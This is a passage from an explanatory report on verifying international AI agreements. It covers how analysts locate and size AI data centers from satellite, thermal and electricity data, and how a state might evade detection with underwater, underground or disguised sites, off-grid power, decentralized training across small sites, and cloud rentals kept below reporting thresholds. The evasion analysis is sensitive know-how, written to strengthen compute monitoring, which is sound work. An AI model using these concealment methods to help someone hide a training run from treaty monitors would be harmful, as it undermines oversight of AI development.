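Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research institute finds AI data centers and estimates their size, largely from commercial satellite images. The analysts look for a combination of features because no single one identifies a data center. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup diesel generators stand in a row along the building's side. A substation, where the high-voltage supply comes in, usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

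Warehouses have the same big flat roofs but little of this machinery. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. From above, both chillers (refrigeration machines) and generators look like shipping containers, but only the chillers have fans. An analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to see most of these features, and better than 30 centimeters to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

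The visible features vary by country and company. Chinese operators often put a roof over the substation, although the cables still come out of it. Operators in the United Arab Emirates may do the same to protect the equipment from the heat. Amazon's standard data center is the most awkward exception because it has no obvious outdoor fans, which are the most useful feature to look for, and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get more power-dense. For now, a site can lack visible fans even if no one is trying to hide them.

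Construction is easier to follow than operation. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, then install the cooling and electrical equipment. This usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters across, can show land clearing. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on can show the planned layout of the server rows.

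The federation's report tested this on a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that indicates a data center. Khazna announced the project in October, when another image showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations.

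The satellite images were therefore useful for checking a company's claims about a known site, but much less useful for recognizing the site in the first place. In its report, the federation doubts that imagery is well suited to finding unknown data centers. There may also be little construction to see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that a developer could put the chips in an ordinary industrial building.

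### From cooling fans to chips in Omaha

Epoch gets most of its first leads from company announcements, news stories, databases and social media. Sometimes a lead gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched images of the area, found freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one that they came across while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

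Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* is an example of analyzing a data center whose location is already known. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has three operating buildings, and the timeline combines satellite images with an air-quality permit. The load in the table is IT power, the electricity used by servers and networking equipment, excluding cooling.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
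| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | Land clearing begins | none | none |
| April 2024 | Building 1 has had a complete roof for six months | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| November 2024 | Building 2 has had a complete roof for eight months, and its cooling towers look finished | 158 MW | 88,000 |
| October 2025 | Building 3 has its generators in place and two towers with fans | 158 MW | 88,000 |
| June 2026 | Building 3 probably starts work | 237 MW | 199,000 |

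The analysts infer the starting dates by assuming that a building is running once it has had a roof for some months and the equipment around it looks complete. An ordinary photograph can't confirm that it is running, because an idle data center and a busy one look much the same.

To estimate power, Epoch's analysts fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

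IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their combined capacity, estimated with a model based on the fans, is 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within about 1% of the fan-based estimate.

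However, a building's cooling capacity can exceed the heat it produces. With a peak PUE of 1.2, towers of this size could serve between 175 and 210 MW of IT equipment, yet the timeline lists only 79 MW for each building. Operators install spare cooling for hot days and breakdowns, but that would probably explain only part of the gap. An analyst who had only the fan count would have estimated the building's power at more than twice Epoch's figure.

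Epoch says that manufacturers' specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. Where the analysts had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, but they had tuned the model on the same reference data, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. They also have to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

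More sources reduce these errors. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. But some of these estimates came directly from reports of the site's power capacity, and one was calculated from a known number of chips. A state hiding a data center would publish neither figure, so a monitor would have to work mostly from the cooling and electrical equipment.

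The last step, from power to chips, depends on knowing who owns the building:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything in the data hall other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. For chips that Nvidia did not make, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74. At that factor, a building with 79 MW of IT power could hold about 65,000 chips that draw 700 watts each. The analysts multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and divide by the speed of an H100 to get H100-equivalents. They usually infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

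Omaha's first and third buildings have the same IT power, but the first holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third 111,000, because their chips differ. A monitor who knew the power of a secret site but not the age of its chips could misjudge its computing power by a factor of nearly three. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The federation's report replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. The Omaha case supports both positions, since the images tracked the buildings well but other evidence was needed to determine what was in them.

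### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch has located

According to Epoch AI, its hub now covers 96 data centers with a total IT power of 15.1 GW, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, up from about 15% when the hub opened in November 2025.

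The interval is wide because nobody knows exactly how many chips are in use or where. Epoch calculates the total from estimates of chip sales, so an error in those estimates changes the percentage even if every site on the list is correct.

The 46% is not an estimate of the chance of finding a hidden data center. Epoch deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes large ones, mainly in the United States, so the figure understates what a determined search could find. But most of the listed sites were in the news or a public database before anyone looked for them in images, and a state hiding a data center would keep it out of both. Epoch also warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant AI computing power.

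A government could search more widely. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering a country of a million square kilometers once would cost at least $15 million. An intelligence service could afford that, and many have their own satellites. Distinguishing data centers from everything else in the images is harder.

### What thermal images add

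Thermal images can help show whether a finished building is running, which Epoch has to guess. Chillers, substations and cooling plants warm up when they carry a load. SatVu, which sells thermal images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images have shown this days or weeks before a public announcement, and that they can also show when only part of a site is running. SatVu makes these claims to investors and gives no error rates.

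SatVu's images have a resolution of 3.5 meters, compared with 120 meters for Landsat-5. A 2,000-square-meter building would fill less than a sixth of one Landsat-5 pixel but more than 160 SatVu pixels. Bernstein thought an analyst needed ten pixels to recognize an enrichment plant. SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026.

A thermal image covers only 16 square kilometers, so imaging a country of a million square kilometers would take 62,500 of them. Thermal images are therefore better for checking suspect sites than for finding them.

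A steady temperature across repeated thermal images could be a second signature. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. An office building warms up in the morning and cools after people leave. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu hopes a future satellite constellation will pass over a site up to 20 times a day, which would be often enough to check for this difference.

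Thermal images would not separate AI from other continuous work. SatVu's publicity uses the example of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which it describes as one of the largest data centers in the United States (SatVu, 2025). The mine has the same hot substations and cooling equipment as an AI site. Scher and Thiergart expect that satellites will be unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and that analysts may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

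Better data on each site only partly solves this. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model trained to identify AI data centers from public information about their infrastructure. Some sites in its training data had public evidence of AI hardware or workloads. The others might or might not have had AI chips, so the researchers could not treat them as examples of ordinary data centers. They describe the model as a screen that raises the share of AI sites in a list, not as a classifier that can determine whether a particular site is an AI data center.

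### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the site size below which each detection method stops working. The table gives their ratings for unconcealed sites. Its largest size, 100,000 H100-equivalents, is what the leading data centers held in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest data center today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.1 million.

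| | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 130 to 150 MW | about 10 MW | about 1 MW | about 100 kW |
| Typical cooling | towers or long rows of chillers | towers or large water-cooled chillers | air-cooled chillers | packaged air conditioners |
| Data centers worldwide above this power | no estimate | 335 to 1,325 | about 1,325 to 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
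| Satellite images | work | work | fail | fail |
| Aircraft and drones | work | work | work partly | fail |
| Electricity records | work | work partly | work partly | fail |
| Documents and informants | work | work | work partly | work partly |

The power figures for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten and assume about a kilowatt per chip. The figure for the largest also includes cooling and other overheads. Facility power at Epoch's 96 sites is about 1.3 times IT power, which gives 130 MW for 100,000 chips. The original Colossus data center, also in Memphis, has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, or 150 MW per 100,000 chips. A workshop of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, enough for one bomb a year, would draw 0.2 MW. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs about 50 times as much power, and one with 100,000 needs about 700 times as much.

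Cooling explains why satellite images can identify a data center with 10,000 chips but not one with 1,000. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual.

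Cooling towers may not be unusual enough on their own to identify a data center. The United States has millions of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters, and if 3% of even four million had towers, that would be 120,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the towers on ordinary buildings tend to be small rooftop units, whereas a data center of this size has large ones on the ground. An analyst would have to make that distinction reliably across a very large number of buildings.

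A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A containerized site with 100 chips needs only two to six indoor cooling units, which release their heat through ordinary outdoor condensers. Packaged air conditioners of this kind are on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Satellite images would not reveal violations of the two strictest limits in proposed treaties, even if the developer made no effort to hide, because 100 and 1,000 H100s could reach those limits in four months. A satellite search would probably find violations only of the two proposals with a ban at 10^27 FLOP.

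A 2023 study by Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (70% confidence interval). They thought this was probably an undercount because they lacked data on company-owned and Chinese facilities, and it is now out of date. Among the 403 American hyperscale sites, a building at the lower quartile for both floor area and power density would draw about 15 MW. Most of the 403 are therefore likely to exceed 10 MW, which would bring the United States alone close to the low end of the worldwide range.

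A treaty that required states to declare their data centers would let inspectors rule out the declared sites and visit the rest. Without such a treaty, an intelligence service has to work out what every site is for.

Newer chips also do more computing per watt, which makes a site's power draw a less reliable guide to its computing capacity. Epoch projects that a fifth building at Omaha will add about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 with 79 MW of IT power, or roughly 0.2 kW each. If that is right, 10 MW will then support about 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A monitor who could find every site above 10 MW, but none below, would miss sites with up to five times as much computing capacity as before.

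### One classifier and four misses

The rating for satellite images at 10,000 chips is based largely on one program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies sites in satellite images as data centers or other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They do not give the number of sites above 10 MW that he tested or the program's false alarm rate, both of which affect how reliable the result is.

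The number of sites in a sample limits what a perfect score can prove. If the true chance of missing a site is p, the chance of finding all n sites is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence, which is 26% for ten sites and about 10% for 30. Showing that the true miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 sites, all of them found.

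Similarly, a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The four misses suggest that small sites are much harder to find, but they can't show that such sites are impossible to find or that the change happens at 10 MW.

The false alarm rate matters even more in a nationwide search. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a country's four million commercial buildings, it would produce 4,000 false leads, at least three times the 2023 estimate of the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Analysts could check 4,000 sites by eye, but not the 40,000 they would face at a rate of one in a hundred.

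Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at this scale but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

### Electricity records

A monitor could also look for data centers in the records of electricity companies. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night, while a data center's use is large and nearly constant. Idle time and maintenance typically keep its average consumption at 60 to 80% of the maximum, according to Epoch AI.

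Many other electricity customers have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. At around 1 MW, so do large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. A 100 kW data center is one of millions of customers with loads of that size.

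Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual load. The combination would also help rule out some false leads. A paper mill has a flat load but no rows of chillers, and a warehouse may resemble a data hall but use little power. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of buildings and the errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only one building in 10,000. Some errors are related, however. Both methods would flag a bitcoin mine, because it is also full of computers that run all day.

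In an ordinary country, a monitor would need electricity companies to share their records, and a state hiding a data center could stop them from doing so. The state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten call this relatively straightforward at any scale and note that American plans for self-powered data centers may make on-site generation look normal.

On-site power stations have their own signatures. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and large air inlets, which show up in satellite images. At the original Colossus site, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but images taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The people who commissioned the flight already knew which building to photograph. The company began removing the extra turbines after local residents complained, and by October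 a satellite image showed 12.

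## Data centers that are concealed or split into small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of satellites, aircraft and electricity records apply to a data center that nobody is trying to hide. If the operator is hiding it, they expect all three methods to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000. They consider these estimates highly uncertain because they did little work on concealment.

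An operator could hide a large site on the seabed, underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. It could also spread the chips over many sites, none of them big enough to attract attention. Or it could wait, since the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year.

### Data centers on the seabed

An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, filled with servers. A cable from shore supplies electricity and a data connection. Seawater carries the heat away, so the site needs no chillers or cooling towers, which analysts look for in satellite images.

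*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a September 2026 study by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser, examines whether a state could hide a frontier training run by putting it underwater. The underwater data centers built so far are small. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, drawing 240 kW. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander is the only commercial operator. Its Shanghai site was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026, and part of it stands above the water.

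Teague and colleagues considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW. Servers and networking would bring the total to about 150 MW, and denser chips could raise it to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably run underwater, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Submarine cables could supply the power, since they already carry gigawatts.

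All of that power ends up as heat in the water. The warming depends on how much water flows past:

ΔT = P ÷ (c × v × w × d)

An underwater cluster warms the passing water by about P/(cvwd), where P is its heat output, c is the heat that warms a cubic meter of water by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the cluster's width, and d is the depth of the layer the heat mixes into. Sea-surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a monitor would struggle to detect less warming than that. For a 200 MW cluster only 100 meters wide, with the heat confined to ten meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming to 0.3 °C. Coastal currents are usually much faster.

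In a lake or sheltered inlet where the water moves at half a centimeter per second, a 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C. In summer, when warm surface water does not mix with the colder water below, the warming would be 2.4 °C. A monitor can therefore use thermal images to watch sheltered waters, where a state might find it easiest to build in secret, but not the open coast.

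Sharper thermal cameras do not solve this. SatVu's HotSat-2 records a shorter infrared wavelength than the two bands scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. Satellites with those bands have much coarser pixels. Researchers once tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant up to 100 km away, but that plant released 5,900 MW at the surface.

The transformers in an underwater data center also hum, at twice the frequency of the power supply (100 or 120 Hz). Teague and colleagues estimated how loud the hum would be, with an uncertainty of ±15 decibels, and compared it with the background noise from shipping. The simplest calculation gives a detection range of 3 to 60 km. They settled on about 5 to 20 km because sound in shallow water loses more energy to the seabed.

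At that range, 25 to 100 listening posts would cover 1,000 km of coast, far fewer than the tens of thousands of sensors that Habib's method for centrifuge motors would need in a large country. But the monitor would have trouble placing them, because most would have to be inside the state's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from its coast. A typical air-dropped listening buoy also transmits for no more than eight hours. Ships, wind farms and oil platforms hum at 100 or 120 Hz too, and a single offshore wind turbine is probably louder than the whole cluster. To confirm a suspicion, the monitor would have to send an underwater drone with sonar, which an alert host could hear.

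Construction is much harder to hide. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can detect a ship that has switched its transponder off. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have built underwater data centers, and any of their staff could become an informant. However, the monitor has to be watching while the work is happening, and a cable laid before an agreement took effect, or one that looked like part of a commercial project, would not stand out.

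Repairs could expose the site again later. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can restart the run after some interruptions, but common faults require a technician to reseat a connector or clean dust off an optical fiber. Microsoft's capsule avoided repairs by leaving broken servers switched off, which is much easier when the servers do not all have to work together on one problem.

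A state could install a lot of spare equipment and route around faults so that its crane ships don't have to keep returning to the same patch of sea, but this would take far more time. Teague and colleagues conclude that a finished site might stay completely hidden, but that a monitor watching ships and shipyards would probably detect it during construction or maintenance. They expect that only a well-resourced state that cares more about secrecy than cost would try to build one.

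### Mines, tunnels and ordinary buildings

Teague and colleagues think a state could hide a data center more easily underground, as Iran did with centrifuges, or inside what looks like an ordinary industrial building than at sea. Technicians can walk to a broken server, trucks can deliver equipment in ordinary shipments, and the staff look like any other staff. If the site is underground, the operator can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. Teague and colleagues offer this ranking as a judgment, without calculations like the ones for the sea.

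Putting the chips underground hides the building from satellite images but doesn't reduce the heat. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 MW, and rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb that for long, so the operator has to bring it to the surface as warm air or warm water. Air released at 10 °C above the outside temperature would have to flow at the 800 cubic meters per second worked out above for a data hall. A large mine may already move hundreds of cubic meters per second through its ventilation shafts. Water released at 10 °C above the river's temperature would have to flow at only a quarter of a cubic meter per second. The 10 MW is about a third of the heat from the 30 MW plutonium reactor, which a large river can conceal.

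Monitors have the advantage once a site reaches 150 MW. A cluster of 100,000 chips at that power gives off five times as much heat as a reactor producing 30 MW of heat, and its vents or outfall would be warm day and night, all year. Teague and colleagues accept that underground and disguised sites may be easier to find than underwater ones once they are running, but think their easier construction outweighs this.

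A disguised building, by contrast, has its heat and power use in plain view, so it needs an innocent explanation for them. Posing as a smelter or a cold-storage warehouse would explain a large, steady electrical load, but a working smelter also receives trainloads of ore and ships metal, and a warehouse has trucks at its doors. A monitor who suspects a particular building can compare what goes in and out with the power it uses. This is slow and only makes sense for a short list of suspects, but the lists described earlier, of large buildings with big cooling plants or steady loads, run to thousands.

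Baker and colleagues think that concealing a data center or splitting it into small sites would cost more than an open data center and involve more accomplices. The extra accomplices may give a monitor the best chance of detection, because their number does not depend on how well the operator hides the heat.

### Power without the grid

Electricity records don't help detect a site that generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a distributed training run, though not easily.

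Powering a concealed data center with a reactor would add signatures. Reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so one that supplied 10 MW would produce about 30 MW of heat, as much as a reactor making one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. It would also leak a little radioactive xenon. A monitor looking for covert nuclear work might therefore notice it first, although it might not stand out at a naval base, where reactors are already present.

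A data center that generates its own power can hide its load from the electricity company, but somebody else may record its fuel supply. At 35% efficiency, generating 10 MW of electricity from diesel takes about 70,000 liters a day, which is more than two road tankers, and 150 MW takes more than 30 tankers a day. A gas pipeline would replace the tankers, but building it would leave traces, and the supplier would know how much gas the site buys. Fuel deliveries are less of a problem for a site of 1,000 chips, which would need a tanker only every four days or so.

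### One training run on many sites

Small sites used to be useless for training a large model. During training, each chip processes a batch of data and calculates a small improvement to the weights, then shares it with the other chips before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this happens several times a second. Developers therefore put the chips in one building, with connections thousands of times faster than home internet.

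Decentralized training reduces how often the sites have to communicate. In a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), every site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a while. The sites then send each other a compressed summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and continue from the same point. Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, the average is a little worse than a single well-coordinated step would have been, and the gap grows with the number of sites.

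*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of such methods, one of which is a big cloud company linking several of its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run on a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that Microsoft and Google are already building linked gigawatt-scale sites. Sites this large are very easy to see, so splitting a run among them solves a shortage of local power but does not conceal the run.

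The other use is training over the internet on small collections of chips, which matters much more to a monitor. The largest run of this kind, by its developers' account, produced a model with 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 counted in any one round. The organizers expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. Together, compression and less frequent exchange cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000 compared with sending full updates at every step. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time.

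The model scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. It got 67.1% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, and did slightly worse on some other tests. The method therefore works at this size, but the run doesn't show that anyone can train a frontier model this way, because it used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

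Consumer hardware can also be used for distributed training. The company Pluralis Research reports in *Agora* (2026) that it trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, whose owners joined and left as they liked. The run took 40 days and was 63% as efficient as a central cluster. The model's size and its 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text imply that the run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring, but most proposals for tracking AI chips do not cover consumer cards.

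The computing power used in these runs has been growing about as fast as in the largest ordinary runs. An earlier internet-wide model, INTELLECT-1, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in late 2024, so the record grew eightfold in roughly 15 months, or about fivefold a year. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but if this growth continued, internet-wide runs would pass 10^25 FLOP around the start of 2028 and would still be about a hundred times smaller than the largest ordinary runs.

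A state would have more money and better-organized sites than these volunteers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates what a determined developer could do with sites that are each below the strictest proposed reporting limit. At ordinary home internet speeds, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data center. The hardware would cost under $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, about $31 million for 10^25 and about $3.8 billion for 10^26.

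The steep rise at the top comes from wasted work. Rahman estimates that the split run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient central run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, but Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger. He considers the conclusion that split runs can cross the proposed thresholds robust, but not the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough text to train on and is willing to keep going for up to two years.

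### What splitting does to a search

Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have the same number of chips as one 100,000-chip data center. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is less than the 10 MW at which satellite searches have been shown to work, and the building would look like thousands of legitimate data centers. They think a state could probably hide such a site if it had the chips, and that it would accept even a 30% increase in cost.

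More sites also give the monitor more chances to find one. If each of the 20 had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 64%. But the chances are not really independent, since a careful operator is careful at every site. Finding one site also does not reveal the other 19, and Rahman points out that the monitor may not be able to prove that the site was part of a larger run.

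Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic between sites an unpromising alternative to looking at buildings, because encryption hides the content and a small site can send less data than the average American household connection could carry. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists traffic monitoring as a possible response but warns that competent adversaries could subvert it.

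It also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would directly hinder the method because a site that holds a whole copy of a large model needs a lot of memory. Rahman recommends such a limit too. If that failed, governments could monitor smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have to deal with far more owners and the system would become more intrusive, extending into private homes if it covered consumer cards.

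Operators can also split a run without owning any buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up cash deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report. A developer would rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each order below the reporting threshold. The paper warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if decentralized training continues to scale. It also cites Mueller's more skeptical view that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it in general would take unrealistic control over the world's computers.

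Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of buildings. A training run split across sites needs more chips than a centralized one, so it leaves more purchases to trace. Rahman also favors tracking chips, along with short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect informants to remain useful even against a very dispersed network, because so many people would have to know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centers. Those numbers may fall if AI takes over more of the engineering.

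### Fewer chips for the same capability

The faster algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, the faster a hidden site can shrink. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The estimate covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Other estimates put the yearly reduction at a factor of about 6, or even 16 to 60.

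The time it takes for a task to shrink from N₁ chips to N₂, if each year divides the requirement by r, is

years = log(N₁ ÷ N₂) ÷ log r

The table applies this to a task that now needs 100,000 chips. The slowest rate, 1.5, is Rahman's assumption for a strict treaty that also restricts research on algorithms.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 100 chips are enough |
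| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters more to the monitor than any improvement in cameras. If an agency took three years to build a search system for 100,000-chip sites, the same training would by then need about 4,000 chips if efficiency improved threefold a year, and fewer than 30 if it improved sixteenfold. Such rates are unlikely to hold steadily for that long, and training cannot shrink indefinitely. But Scher and Thiergart also warn that progress could accelerate, because AI may automate research on algorithms early.

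The power a task needs falls faster than the number of chips it needs, because computing per watt also improves, by about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut a task's power needs from 130 MW today to 10 MW after about 20 months.

The usual reply is that the developers with the most computing power also benefit from better algorithms, so they stay ahead. Scher and Thiergart call this the "performance effect." Rahman cites growth of 3.5 times a year in spending on frontier training and 1.37 times a year in computing power per dollar, which together mean that the computing power used for frontier training grows almost fivefold a year. At that rate, a hidden site that starts with a tenth of the frontier's computing power and adds no chips would have less than 1/200 of the frontier's after two years.

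This is reassuring if the danger is a rival pulling ahead, because a small secret program would fall further behind each year. It is much less reassuring if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because at the threefold rate the hidden site would reach that ability about two years after the frontier did, however far the frontier had advanced by then.

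The reply also assumes that frontier training runs can keep growing. Under a treaty that capped training at 10^24 FLOP, law-abiding developers would stop there, and a hidden site capable of 10^25 FLOP could train a model with more computation than anyone else. Enforcing such a treaty would therefore require finding much smaller sites than intelligence services have to find today. If the treaty also slowed research on algorithms, as Rahman assumes, that would gain some time, but secret programs could do that research too.

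## Buying trails: centrifuge parts, uranium and AI chips

Purchases can reveal a covert program before there are cooling towers or heat to detect, because a state has to obtain equipment before it can run it. Much of the evidence also lies outside the suspected country, in manufacturers' order records, freight companies' shipping papers and banks' payment records. Sales staff may remember a customer who knew little about the business he claimed to be in.

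A state that wants to hide its purchases usually hides the buyer. It sets up a front company, a firm whose stated business is not its real one, and gives a false reason for the order. A middleman in a third country then receives the goods and ships them on. Each extra step makes the records harder to follow but involves another person who may reveal the purchase.

### What a centrifuge program has to buy

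The rotor, the spinning cylinder inside a gas centrifuge, has to be light, very strong and almost perfectly balanced. Few factories need parts with all three properties. The main exporting countries coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group keeps one list of goods made specially for nuclear work and another of dual-use goods, which also have civilian uses. Exporters need a government license for anything on either list.

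Most of what Iran bought for its first centrifuges, between 1985 and 1997, is on the dual-use list. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, listed the purchases in a history of centrifuge technology published around 2004. The table's last column gives examples of innocent buyers.

| Item | Use in a centrifuge program | Who else buys it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-strength aluminum | Rotors of early machines | Aircraft makers |
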